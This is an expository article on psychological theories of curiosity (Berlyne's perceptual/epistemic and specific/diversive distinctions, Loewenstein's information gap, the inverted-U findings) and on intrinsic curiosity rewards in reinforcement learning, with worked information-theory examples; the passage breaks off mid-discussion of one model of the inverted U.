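# Kinds of curiosity in psychology and their counterparts in the reward functions of learning machines

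## Curiosity in psychology and reward in learning machines

Curiosity is the desire to find something out. Experimental psychologists began to study it in the late nineteenth century, and some later psychologists divided it into kinds. Since about 1990, machine learning researchers have used the word in a more exact sense, for formulas that give a learning program a numerical reward for encountering something new to it or for learning from what it encounters. Only some of these researchers had a psychological theory in mind when they wrote their formulas.

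"Epistemic" and "diversive" curiosity belong to two different distinctions drawn by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. He contrasted epistemic curiosity (a drive relieved by gaining knowledge) with perceptual curiosity (a drive relieved by perceiving a stimulus). Separately, he contrasted diversive exploration, which seeks stimulation from any source, with specific exploration, which seeks one missing piece of information. Empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe, is often listed as a curiosity reward, but it comes from information theory and robotics, not from the psychology of curiosity.

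### Curiosity and intrinsic motivation

Psychologists have no agreed definition of curiosity. According to Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, a common view is that curiosity is internally motivated information-seeking. On this view, someone who pays a small sum to learn how a gamble will turn out before betting on it is seeking information but is not curious, because the information is worth money. An observer often can't tell whether the motive is internal. A monkey that works at a colour-discrimination task for a look at its surroundings may simply want the look, or it may assume that the view will show it something useful, and it cannot report which. Kidd and Hayden therefore call curiosity a drive state for information, whatever the reason for the drive.

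That definition works in a laboratory, but it leaves out the part that most people would think essential. *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review by Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, keeps that part. It describes a growing consensus that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and does not aim at completing a task.

The second condition is close to what psychologists call intrinsic motivation. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's standard definition, from 2000, is doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, follows Deci and Ryan in crediting the term to Harry Harlow, who reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any explicit reward.

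The theory of the day held that all behaviour traces back to bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Harlow's monkeys were hard to explain this way, and so were rats that crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces. A defender of the theory could reply that exploring had become attractive by association, since animals that look around tend to find food. Barto recounts two findings against this reply. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. And a reward learned by association loses its force unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without that support. Most psychologists concluded that exploration is rewarding in its own right. Barto adds that exploring may well still help an animal survive, and that evolution may have made it rewarding for that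 reason, even though the animal doesn't explore in order to survive.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, a description of its situation, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

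More reward over what period? The usual answer is the return, a sum of all future rewards in which later ones count for less. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard form, which for a single run comes to

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or a reward of 10 two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the later reward counts as 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and the best policy is to wait. With $\gamma = 0.6$ it counts as 3.6, and the best policy takes the 5. Because chance affects both the environment and, often, the policy, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over the ways things might go. The expected return from a given state onwards is that state's value, and a state with no immediate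 reward can have a high value because of where it leads.

Some agents also learn a world model, an estimate of what follows from each action in each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the model as an optional element. A model-free agent adjusts its policy directly from experience, while a model-based agent can use its model to predict what an action would lead to before taking it. Several of the rewards that researchers have called curious need a world model, because they are calculated from how badly the model predicted or how much it has just improved.

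Reinforcement learning theory barely addresses where the reward comes from. As Barto points out, a well-posed problem needs only a bounded function that assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. The learning procedure is the same whether the number stands for food, points in a game or the strangeness of a noise. A designer can therefore build a curious agent by changing only the reward.

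### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

In most applications, the designer supplies both the task and its reward, such as points for winning or a penalty for each dish a robot breaks. Machine-learning researchers call a reward intrinsic when the agent's learning algorithm computes it rather than receiving it from the task. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) traces such a reward to the agent's history and its current model. A 2023 survey, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes extrinsic reward as the output of a static function of the environment. For example, a task that gives ten points for reaching a certain square gives ten points every time, whereas a reward for novelty shrinks with each visit, although nothing outside the agent has changed.

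In psychology, whether motivation is intrinsic depends on the reason for acting, not on where the reward originates. The roboticists Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan have complained that their own field confuses the two. Their 2008 paper *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* illustrates the distinction with a child doing homework. A child who works to escape parental punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. If the child works because good results will lead to a dream job, the motive is internal, since nobody else is applying pressure, but still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the mathematics is intrinsically motivated. Like the dream-job motive, a reward that a robot computes from its own battery gauge is internal, but Oudeyer and Kaplan would not count it as intrinsic.

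The word "inside" is also ambiguous. Textbook diagrams put the source of reward in the environment, which makes all reward look external. Barto replies that the agent in the diagram corresponds only to the part of an animal that learns from reward, and that the "environment" includes the rest of the animal's brain and body. On this reading, every reward signal originates within the organism, including the one that follows a pat on the head, so location cannot separate intrinsic from extrinsic reward. Barto denies that there is a sharp distinction and proposes a continuum based on how directly a rewarded activity bears on evolutionary success, with eating near one end and play near the other.

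Neuroscientists who borrow from machine learning have distinguished extrinsic from intrinsic reward in yet another way. Modirshanechi and colleagues define extrinsic rewards as the gains and penalties in an experiment, and intrinsic rewards as whatever else makes a stimulus appealing. This definition is convenient for analysing data, but under it a volunteer who looks at a novel picture to please the experimenter would count as intrinsically rewarded.

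It is safest to use "intrinsic motivation" for the psychologists' sense and "intrinsic reward" for the computing one, because the two don't always coincide. For example, an engineer may add a novelty bonus to a game-playing agent only to help it find points sooner. The bonus is an intrinsic reward, but the resulting exploration is extrinsic in the psychologists' sense because, at least from the engineer's point of view, it serves a separate outcome.

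### How the vocabulary entered computing

Barto finds an early analogue of intrinsic motivation in AM, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1976, whose search followed hand-written rules about what counts as interesting. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made "curiosity" a technical term. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined it as "the desire to improve a predictor of the reactions of an environment". The predictor was a world model, and the agent received a reward in proportion to the change in how reliable the model's predictions were. In a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

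The sixteen references in this paper concern neural networks, control and learning algorithms. None is to a work on the psychology of curiosity, so any resemblance to Berlyne's epistemic curiosity did not come from a citation of Berlyne. Schmidhuber's stated purpose was practical. World models are useful for control tasks, but training them by random exploration is slow, and curiosity was meant to speed it up.

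Oudeyer and Kaplan published a typology of computational motives in 2007 and explicitly grounded it in Berlyne's psychological theory in a 2008 paper. Berlyne had argued that exploration depends mostly on properties such as novelty, surprisingness and complexity, which he called collative because each depends on comparing pieces of information. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore classed a motive as intrinsic if it depends on comparing information regardless of what the information means. Seeking surprising situations of any kind is intrinsic by this definition, but seeking food or water is not.

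They sorted the motives that pass into three classes. *Knowledge-based* motives compare what the agent expected with what it then observed. *Competence-based* motives depend on how close the agent came to a goal it set itself. *Morphological* motives depend on structure among the agent's present inputs, such as how closely a sound keeps time with a movement, and not on anything it has learned. A morphological motive typically stays fixed, whereas the other two typically change as the agent learns, so a situation that was interesting can become dull. Schmidhuber's reward is knowledge-based.

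Machine learning researchers could borrow from Berlyne more easily because he had already borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of communication. In 1965 he wrote that the collative properties have close links with information theory and that one could discuss them all in its terms. He added that the uncertainty is subjective because it depends on the probabilities that the person or animal assigns, very nearly as a world model does in a learning machine.

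Wu (2015) went further in the book draft *Computational Curiosity*, setting out Berlyne's categories in the first chapter and then grouping earlier computer models by the collative property each one used. Wu also criticized the machine-learning tradition because its agents always seek to learn, mostly on the assumption that there is something to learn. A person, by contrast, may have every opportunity to learn and no wish to, or may be curious about something while knowing that little will come of it.

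Empowerment was not part of this history. Reviews like that of Modirshanechi and colleagues later grouped it with curiosity, listing it as an intrinsic reward together with novelty, surprise and information gain. Textbooks now cover all of these rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, has a section on intrinsic motivation as a way of training agents without task reward.

### Measuring uncertainty and information

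Most of these rewards use a few quantities from information theory, which one example can introduce. A bag holds two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it. The chance of heads is 3/4 and the chance of tails is 1/4, because the two coins are equally likely to be drawn, the two-headed coin always lands heads, and the fair coin lands heads half the time.

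The surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If a coin has a 3/4 probability of landing heads, tails has a surprise of 2 bits and heads, which is more likely, has a surprise of 0.415 bits.

Entropy is the average surprise over all the outcomes, and it measures how uncertain one is before looking. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, use it to measure how varied an agent's actions are. The formula is

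$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The coin from the bag has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a coin known to be two-headed has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Suppose somebody reveals which coin came out of the bag. The toss still has 1 bit of entropy if it is the fair coin and none if it is the two-headed one. Each happens half the time, so the average entropy is 0.5 bits, down from 0.811. The mutual information between the identity of the coin and the result of the toss is therefore 0.311 bits.

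Divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a new belief has moved from an old one:

$$D = \sum_x p_{\text{new}}(x)\log_2\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Before the toss, each coin has probability 1/2. If the toss comes up heads, the probability of the two-headed coin rises to 2/3, that of the fair coin drops to 1/3, and the divergence is 0.082 bits. If it comes up tails, the coin must be fair, and the divergence is 1 bit. When the beliefs are about how the world works, this divergence is the information gain from the observation. Its average over the two results is 3/4 × 0.082 + 1/4 × 1, or 0.311 bits. This equals the mutual information between the coin and the toss, as the expected information gain always does.

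Of the 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the toss, 0.311 are reducible. They exist only because nobody knows which coin it is, and enough tosses would settle that. The remaining 0.5 bits are irreducible. They are the average of 0 bits for the coin with no randomness and 1 bit for the coin whose next toss nobody can predict, however long they study it.

In 1991, Schmidhuber identified a problem with one of his own earlier designs, which rewarded an agent whenever its world model predicted wrongly. He noted that in a partly random environment, such an agent ends up concentrating on what is "inherently unpredictable", where it keeps making errors but its model never improves. He wanted an agent that spent little time on what it had already modelled well or could not learn to model better.

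### Four rooms

A small invented world with four rooms lets us compare the rewards on equal terms. Three of the rooms each have a box with two buttons, left and right, and a light that shows red or green after each press.

| Room | What it holds | What the agent has done there |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp room | A box on which left always gives red and right always gives green | Pressed each button 100 times |
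| New room | A box identical to the one in the lamp room | Never pressed either button |
| Static room | A box whose light is red or green at random, whichever button the agent presses | Pressed each button 100 times |
| Hub | Four doors, each of which opens by an action of its own | |

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the room the agent is in and the colour of the light, if there is one. The actions are pressing either of the two buttons or, in the hub, opening a door in one of four ways. No room carries any task reward, so any preference an agent has between rooms must come from an intrinsic reward. The world model keeps a separate record for each box, so the agent learns nothing about the new room from 200 presses in the lamp room.

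The lamp room and the new room work the same way and differ only in how much experience the agent has of them. The agent has lost nearly all its uncertainty about the lamp room but none about the new room, where a few presses would remove most of it. The agent has pressed as many times in the static room as in the lamp room, but the static room's box works differently. After 200 presses the agent's best estimate is still close to even odds, and another 200 would not change that. The hub has no light to predict, but the example includes it because the agent can choose there which of four doors will open.

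## Berlyne's kinds of curiosity and exploration

In a 1954 paper, Daniel Berlyne distinguished perceptual from epistemic curiosity by what would satisfy the person or animal. His 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity* distinguished specific from diversive exploration by whether the person or animal is after anything in particular. He used both distinctions in a 1966 survey for the journal *Science*, which also describes many of his and his colleagues' experiments. The survey later appeared in Spanish as Berlyne (1970), *Curiosidad y exploracion*.

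### Perceptual and epistemic curiosity

New, surprising, complex or ambiguous sights and sounds arouse perceptual curiosity, which fades as an animal keeps looking or listening. In *Curiosity and Exploration*, Byman (2001) describes three ways of acting on this curiosity. A person entering a room may fix their eyes on one object, walk towards it, or pick it up and take parts off it.

Epistemic curiosity needs knowledge to relieve it, and by knowledge Berlyne meant information that a person stores as ideas and can use to guide later behaviour. He applied the term "epistemic" mainly to humans. A person can act on epistemic curiosity by observing, asking someone, consulting a book or thinking. Thinking can produce an answer without any new stimulus.

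Perceptual and epistemic curiosity often occur together. In Byman's example, a child leafing through an animal book stops at a picture of a kiwi, stares at it, and then asks whether it is a bird. The staring is perceptual and the question is epistemic. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that Berlyne thought the two drives were closely related.

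### Specific and diversive exploration

In specific exploration, a person or animal turns to a particular source because it may supply a missing piece of information. Someone looking at a blurred picture, for instance, wants to see that same picture sharpened. In diversive exploration, the person or animal seeks stimulation, whatever its source or content, provided that it has about the right amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or change. Berlyne's examples include monkeys in a closed box, which will work for up to 19 hours at a stretch to open a door and see into the next room, and people in a dark room with buttons that turn on patterns of coloured light, who prefer the most varied and least predictable sequences.

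Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations:

| | Specific exploration | Diversive exploration |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceptual** | Pressing a key to see a blurred picture sharpened | Working to open a door for a view of whatever is outside |
| **Epistemic** | Trying to find out who wrote a quotation | Opening an encyclopedia at random on a dull afternoon |

The encyclopedia is the only one of these examples without a counterpart in Berlyne's 1966 article. He introduced epistemic curiosity there while discussing specific exploration and traced it to a conflict between ideas, so it is about a particular subject from the start. Later psychologists added the fourth combination, diversive epistemic curiosity. McNary (2024), who re-examined the founding research on curiosity, lists a 2003 questionnaire by Jordan Litman and Charles Spielberger that has a separate scale for it.

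"Epistemic" and "diversive" belong to different distinctions, though popular accounts sometimes contrast them. *Diversive Curiosity*, an online explainer, calls diversive curiosity one of Berlyne's two primary forms and contrasts it with epistemic curiosity, which it describes as deep investigation of specific topics. Under Berlyne's distinctions, the person with the encyclopedia is exploring both epistemically and diversively, while the person with the blurred picture is doing neither.

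Sources also disagree about the dates. Kidd and Hayden credit both distinctions to the 1954 paper, which is probably a mistake. Ady and colleagues and McNary both cite pages in the originals, placing the perceptual–epistemic distinction on page 180 of the 1954 paper and the specific–diversive distinction around page 80 of the 1960 book. Byman also dates the specific–diversive distinction to 1960. The mistake may have arisen because the book discusses perceptual and epistemic curiosity too.

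Putting a person in the agent's place in the earlier four-room world illustrates these categories. In the new room, they might want to see what the light does (perceptual curiosity) or to know the rule that connects the buttons to the colours (epistemic curiosity). Either way, the exploration is specific, and a few button presses would end it. Someone bored after hours in the lamp room will take any door, which is diversive exploration. They might prefer the static room to the new room because its colour keeps varying, even though there is nothing there to learn.

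### How missing information leads to exploration

Berlyne explained specific exploration by a chain of causes that begins with the collative properties of a stimulus, which include novelty, surprise, complexity, incongruity, variability and puzzlingness. These properties depend on a comparison, either between things that are present together or between the present and the past. A red square, for example, is novel only to someone who hasn't seen it before, though its colour doesn't depend on what the viewer has seen. Berlyne contrasted collative properties with psychophysical properties, such as colour and loudness, which depend on physical energy, and with ecological properties, which depend on a stimulus's connection with benefit or harm.

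The comparison may produce conflict, in which the stimulus sets off incompatible responses at the same time. According to Byman, the degree of conflict depends on how many responses compete, how strongly they oppose each other, and their relative and absolute strength. Berlyne used the term "conceptual conflict" for conflict between thoughts, beliefs or attitudes, and he took it to be the cause of epistemic curiosity. He hypothesized that conflict was what all the collative properties had in common.

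Conflict then raises arousal, which is how awake, alert or excited the person or animal is. Researchers can measure it through brain waves, muscle tension, breathing, pupil width or the electrical behaviour of the skin. Berlyne's group recorded brief electrical changes in the skin of the palm or the sole of the foot. These changes were larger for surprising pictures than for equally novel but unsurprising ones. They also grew with complexity, incongruity and conflict, and shrank as the same picture was repeated.

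Berlyne thought this state was unpleasant and called it curiosity. *A shared novelty seeking basis for creativity and curiosity* quotes his 1966 definition of curiosity as a "condition of discomfort" that comes from having too little information and sets off specific exploration. Looking, asking or thinking may supply the missing information. If that information favours one response over its competitors, the conflict ends and arousal falls. The relief acts as a reward, so the person or animal becomes more likely to do the same thing again.

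Such a mechanism plausibly exists because a brain has to let one course of action go ahead and hold back the others, and a deadlock could endanger an animal that must act at once. Exploring a strange object can remove the disturbance it causes, but Berlyne noted that the object can also provoke terror, and that running away removes the disturbance too. Whether the animal explores or flees seems to depend on how disturbing the object is, how aroused the animal already was, and the animal's individual character. Berlyne gave no rule for combining these factors, so his theory can explain either reaction afterwards more easily than it can predict one.

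### Experiments on uncertainty

To test the theory on epistemic curiosity, Berlyne's group varied how uncertain people were. In two experiments, people read literary quotations, each followed by the names of two or three possible authors. Each name had a number that supposedly showed how many of 100 schoolteachers had picked that author. People were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly split.

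Both changes increase entropy. Two equally likely authors give 1 bit of uncertainty and three give 1.585 bits, while two authors with probabilities of 90% and 10% give only 0.469 bits. The findings therefore fit the idea that curiosity grows with subjective uncertainty, though perhaps not without limit. Berlyne reported studies by others in which adults sought more information as the uncertainty and the stakes rose, but also signs that people can search less when both are very high.

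In another experiment, people read questions about invertebrates and chose the ones they most wanted answered. They were most curious about the better-known animals, questions that surprised them, and questions about unlikely traits in a species. The preference for better-known animals suggests that curiosity is not just a taste for the unfamiliar. Berlyne had predicted this preference because familiar concepts have more and stronger associations that can conflict. A simpler possible explanation is that people need to know something about a subject before they can notice what they don't know. George Loewenstein later based his information-gap theory on a similar idea.

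A third set of experiments tested whether ending uncertainty is rewarding in itself. People saw a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. They were more likely to press when this brought up a sharp version of the same picture than when it brought up a sharp picture of something else. If they had only wanted something clear to look at, the two should have worked equally well. The sharp version also seemed most rewarding when the blur was moderate, so that viewers could make out something but could still guess many different things. Berlyne called these results preliminary.

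### Exploration that begins with too little stimulation

Monotony prompts diversive exploration, which does not require a specific question to answer. Berlyne supposed that a nervous system works best when its surroundings are moderately demanding. A long time in an unchanging environment impairs various psychological functions, and after several hours both people and animals do much more diversive exploration. Rats will press a bar even if the only result is a click, a buzz or a slightly brighter light.

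Researchers disagree about whether a bored person's arousal is too low or too high. Byman describes it as below its best level, so that exploring raises it. But Byman also reports that the psychologist H. Day, who extended Berlyne's theory in the 1960s, defined boredom as heightened arousal caused by repetition or monotony. If Day was right, bored people and puzzled people are both too aroused, and only the cause differs.

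Berlyne's evidence for two separate motives includes experiments in which people saw two patterns, one more complex than the other, and then chose which to see again. They tended to choose the more complex pattern after looking for a second or less, and the simpler one after looking for three seconds or more. Berlyne's explanation was that a glimpse leaves people curious about the complex pattern, whereas a longer look satisfies their curiosity, so other preferences determine their choice. In related work, people tended to rate the patterns that attracted specific exploration as "interesting" and those that attracted diversive exploration as "pleasing".

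A fixed preference for complexity can't explain the reversal. The reversal is weaker evidence about boredom, because the choice of the simpler pattern did not follow a period of monotony, and Berlyne thought aesthetic taste was probably involved. The psychologist Joachim Wohlwill later separated the two motives. According to Byman, he used "affective exploration" for looking at something because it is enjoyable, and kept "diversive exploration" for seeking stimulation to relieve boredom or raise arousal.

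Berlyne's rat experiments tested the role of arousal more directly, by accident. His group had to house some rats beside a room full of noisy counting equipment, and later found a quieter room for the rest. Training days alternated with test days for eight days. On a training day, each rat spent 30 minutes in a box where a stimulus, such as a buzzer or a brighter light, came on every minute. Two bars then appeared for 15 minutes, and pressing either one produced a second of light or buzzer, which was either the stimulus the rat had just been exposed to or a novel one. On test days the bars had no effect.

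The rats from the noisy room pressed more for the familiar stimulus, and those from the quiet room pressed more for the novel one. Berlyne explained this unexpected result with three assumptions: the noise had left the first group more aroused; a stimulus raises arousal more if it is novel, and more if the animal is already aroused; and a moderate rise in arousal is more rewarding than a small or a large one. On these assumptions, a novel buzz raises a calm rat's arousal by about the right amount to be rewarding, but it raises an agitated rat's arousal too much, so the agitated rat prefers a familiar buzz.

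Since Berlyne had devised the explanation to fit the result, it needed a new test. The group injected some rats with methamphetamine, which raises arousal, and others with salt water, and this time used only changes in the light. The average number of presses in a 15-minute session was:

| Session | Change in the light | Methamphetamine | Salt water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Familiar | 9.0 | 4.8 |
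| Training | Novel | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| Test | Familiar | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Test | Novel | 6.5 | 10.7 |

The drug reversed the preference, as Berlyne had predicted. In both kinds of session, the salt-water rats pressed more than twice as often for the novel change as for the familiar one, and the drugged rats pressed more than twice as often for the familiar one. The article gives only averages, without group sizes or a measure of spread, so the reliability of the difference is hard to judge. If the difference is real, the appeal of novelty depends on the animal's condition as well as on what it has seen before, whereas a simple novelty bonus in a machine depends only on past visits.

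The best amount of stimulation also changes with age. Berlyne cited studies in which newborns looked longest at a 2-by-2 checkerboard, eight-week-olds preferred a moderately complex one, and 20-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 one.

### Whether diversive exploration is a form of curiosity

In a line that Ady and colleagues quote from the 1966 article, Berlyne wrote that diversive exploration seemed "to be motivated by factors quite different from curiosity". He reasoned that it doesn't follow from partial information about what the animal goes on to find. The monkey at the door need not have any question about the next room, and without a question there is no conflict for the new information to resolve.

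Loewenstein raised the same doubt in a 1994 review and again in a 2014 paper with Markey, and Ady and colleagues also leave diversive curiosity out of their account. McNary is the harshest critic. He traces the term to a 1965 doctoral thesis by Day and argues that it is a misreading of Berlyne that has damaged the measurement of curiosity ever since. McNary examined eleven questionnaires that cite Berlyne as a foundation and judged only one to be even partly consistent with his theory.

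McNary also states that Berlyne never used the word "curiosity" for diversive exploration, but this may be wrong. Byman cites a 1971 work by Day and Berlyne for the claim that diversive curiosity, too, results from uncertainty but leads people to seek entertainment or new experiences. If the phrase "diversive curiosity" is in the original, Berlyne co-wrote a work containing it five years after he had distinguished the two motives. But Byman may have paraphrased, since McNary cites the same work and writes only of diversive exploratory behaviour.

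Some later psychologists had theoretical reasons to call the diversive motive curiosity, despite what Berlyne wrote in 1971. Spielberger and Starr proposed in 1994 that exploration results from two drives, curiosity and anxiety. When curiosity is strong and anxiety is weak, people explore diversively. Specific exploration occurs when anxiety is higher but still moderate, and it is pleasant partly because it reduces the anxiety. Byman observes that this theory does not need a separate drive of specific curiosity. The theory nearly reverses Berlyne's view, because diversive exploration is now the kind driven most purely by curiosity.

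A Japanese research tradition treats diversive and specific curiosity as two forms of epistemic curiosity. It comes from a theory by Hatano and Inagaki, which Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*. In this theory, each person is inclined to process a certain level of information. Diversive curiosity begins when the supply falls below that level and the person gets bored. Specific curiosity begins when information is incomplete or doesn't fit together. Contrary to Berlyne's view, it need not be unpleasant. People tend to avoid information if there is far too much of it or if the mismatch is too great.

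This theory gives a clear meaning to the fourth cell of the table, where a bored person wants facts or ideas and not just noise. Nishikawa and colleagues gave an English version of a questionnaire based on the theory to 687 students at a British university, and the answers supported a division into two factors. This is evidence for two distinguishable tendencies, but it can't show whether both should be called curiosity.

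Part of the dispute is about how to define curiosity. If it is any drive for information, as Kidd and Hayden propose, then a bored person who wants information is curious. But Berlyne also distinguished specific from diversive exploration by their causes, and that distinction holds whether or not both are called curiosity. A bout of specific exploration ends when the person gets the answer, and an equally entertaining substitute does not end it. In diversive exploration, the person isn't looking for a particular answer, so a substitute works well.

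### Some hard cases

Someone who opens a news feed while waiting for a bus, with nothing in mind, is exploring diversively, and a game would have served as well. If a headline then mentions a resignation without saying who resigned, and the reader wants to find out, the exploration becomes specific and a game would no longer do. Byman writes that exploration can't be specific and diversive at the same time but that one can follow the other, and much scrolling may be a quick alternation between them. Scrolling is epistemic to the extent that the reader wants to know things, and closer to perceptual if they just like the changing pictures. Someone who keeps refreshing the feed for an election result is exploring specifically from the start.

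A rat that crosses an electrified floor to reach a new area is harder to classify. The shock shows how strong the motive is, but not what kind. By Berlyne's definitions the behaviour is probably perceptual, since epistemic curiosity involves symbolic knowledge. It would be specific if the rat had caught a sound or smell from the far side and wanted to identify it, and diversive if the rat had been in a bare cage for hours and wanted a change. To tell these apart, an experimenter could offer a different new area with no shock, which a rat that was only bored should choose.

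Berlyne's own findings are weak evidence against boredom as the explanation here. He reported that pain, fear, hunger and noise make people less willing to seek novel or complex stimuli, and his drugged rats turned away from novelty too. A painful floor should therefore weaken diversive exploration. But the rat may have set off before it felt any shock, and danger does not always stop an animal from investigating. Berlyne mentions that a bird may approach a strange object at the risk of its life.

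Reading an encyclopedia at random may begin as purely diversive exploration, but it often doesn't stay that way. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* allows that boredom may be the reason for going to Wikipedia, then describes spending the next three hours on the Mongol invasions of Japan. A reader who wanted only variety could have kept pressing Wikipedia's random-article button. This reader stayed with the Mongols, presumably because each page raised questions that another page about them could answer. For Berlyne, the curiosity would have begun with the first of those questions, whereas for Hatano and Inagaki it could have begun when the bored reader opened the site.

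## Litman's interest and deprivation curiosity

The psychologist Jordan Litman distinguished interest curiosity, in which a person wants to know something because learning it would be pleasant, from deprivation curiosity, in which the person wants to know because not knowing is unpleasant. The second type draws heavily on George Loewenstein's 1994 theory, which treated curiosity in general as a feeling of deprivation.

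### The information gap

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, argued that people become curious when they notice an information gap, the difference between what they know and what they want to know. Most ignorance doesn't create this gap, because people don't want the missing information. For example, few people mind that they can't name the mayor of a town they have never heard of.

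People usually need some knowledge before they notice a gap. Smus writes in *The Psychology of Curiosity*, a set of notes on Loewenstein's paper, that people who know little about a subject focus on what they know, but at some point switch to what they don't know as they learn more. Someone who can name five of the 50 US states probably thinks about those five, while someone who can name 45 is more likely to think about the missing five. Both the proportion and the number missing affect how large the gap feels. Knowing four of the five states on the Pacific leaves a larger gap than knowing 49 of the 50, although one state is missing in each case. Knowing 40 of the 50 leaves a larger gap still, because a fifth are missing, as with the Pacific states, but that fifth is ten states.

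Smus also describes two of the experiments in the paper. In one, people uncovered more squares on a grid when the squares formed a picture of one animal than when each square showed a different animal, presumably because each part made them more aware of the missing whole. In the other, people who first had to guess which states lie furthest east, north and south, and who learned at once whether they were right, became more curious than people who had not guessed, because a wrong guess makes a gap in knowledge hard to ignore.

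Later work suggests that the gap only partly explains why people seek information. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with 2,361 people. Participants wanted information more when the question was important or prominent, and also when they expected good news. Someone can therefore be curious about a medical test result but choose not to see it because they expect bad news.

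### Curiosity and confidence

If people need some knowledge to notice a gap, and enough knowledge closes it, curiosity should be strongest at an intermediate level of knowledge. Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested this prediction in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009). Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology read 40 trivia questions in a brain scanner. They silently guessed each answer, then rated their curiosity from 1 to 7 and their confidence in the guess from 0 to 100%.

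Curiosity followed an inverted U. The fitted curve was

$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is confidence as a fraction and curiosity is in standard deviations above or below the student's own average. The formula gives −0.49 for a student with no confidence and −0.88 for one who is certain. Its peak, 0.52, is at a confidence of 46%. Three quarters of the students had individual peaks between 45% and 55%.

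Curiosity had a correlation of 0.44 with $P(1-P)$, which means that $P(1-P)$ accounts for about a fifth of the variation in curiosity. Much of the rest presumably depends on what the question is about.

The ratings also predicted behaviour. In another experiment, students had to use up a limited token or wait to see an answer, and they did so more often when they were more curious. In a third, 12 students came back 11 to 16 days later. Among the questions they had guessed wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. The samples were small and came from one very selective university.

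The low end of the curve needs more explanation than the high end, because uncertainty about the answer can't by itself explain why a student with no idea who wrote a song isn't curious. $P(1-P)$ measures doubt about whether a guess is right. This student is almost sure that any guess is wrong, so $P(1-P)$ is close to zero, even though the student's uncertainty about the songwriter is as great as it could be.

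### Explanations of the inverted U

Loewenstein and Russell Golman's later mathematical version of the theory deals with this by multiplying uncertainty by attention. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, give it as

$$C \propto w \times H$$

where $C$ is curiosity, $H$ is the entropy of the possible answers and $w$ is the attention or importance the person gives the question. Suppose that somebody asks which planet is the hottest. A person who knows nothing about the planets might consider all eight equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, but give the question a weight of only 0.1. A person torn between Venus and Mercury has only 1 bit of uncertainty but might give it a weight of 0.8. The second person is more curious, by 0.8 to 0.3. (The weights are invented, and the theory needs some independent way to measure them, since otherwise it could fit any result.)

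Ten and colleagues compare seven explanations of the inverted U. Four of them describe a psychological mechanism:

| Theory | With very little knowledge | With full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Berlyne's conflict theory | No answer comes to mind strongly enough to compete | Only one answer comes to mind |
| Information gap | The question gets little attention | No uncertainty remains |
| Region of proximal learning | The person has no feeling of nearly knowing | The person can recall the answer |
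| Achievement motivation | Success looks impossible | Success looks certain |

The other three begin with what a learner who has limited time ought to study. In one of them, by Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths, the learner tries to maximise the value of its knowledge,

$$V = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the chance of meeting topic $i$ in future and $c_i$ is the learner's confidence of responding correctly to it. Suppose that confidence grows with study time $t$ as $c = 1 - e^{-t}$, quickly at first and then more slowly. A little more study then raises $V$ in proportion to $p(1-c)$.

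If every topic is equally likely to come up, this gain is greatest when $c$ is 0, so the learner should always study whatever is newest, and there is no inverted U. But if the topics a learner has met most often are also the most likely to come up again, $p$ grows with $t$, which equals $-\ln(1-c)$. The gain is then proportional to $-(1-c)\ln(1-c)$, which is zero at both ends and peaks at a confidence of about 63%. Skills that improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again also produce an inverted U, with the peak at 50%.

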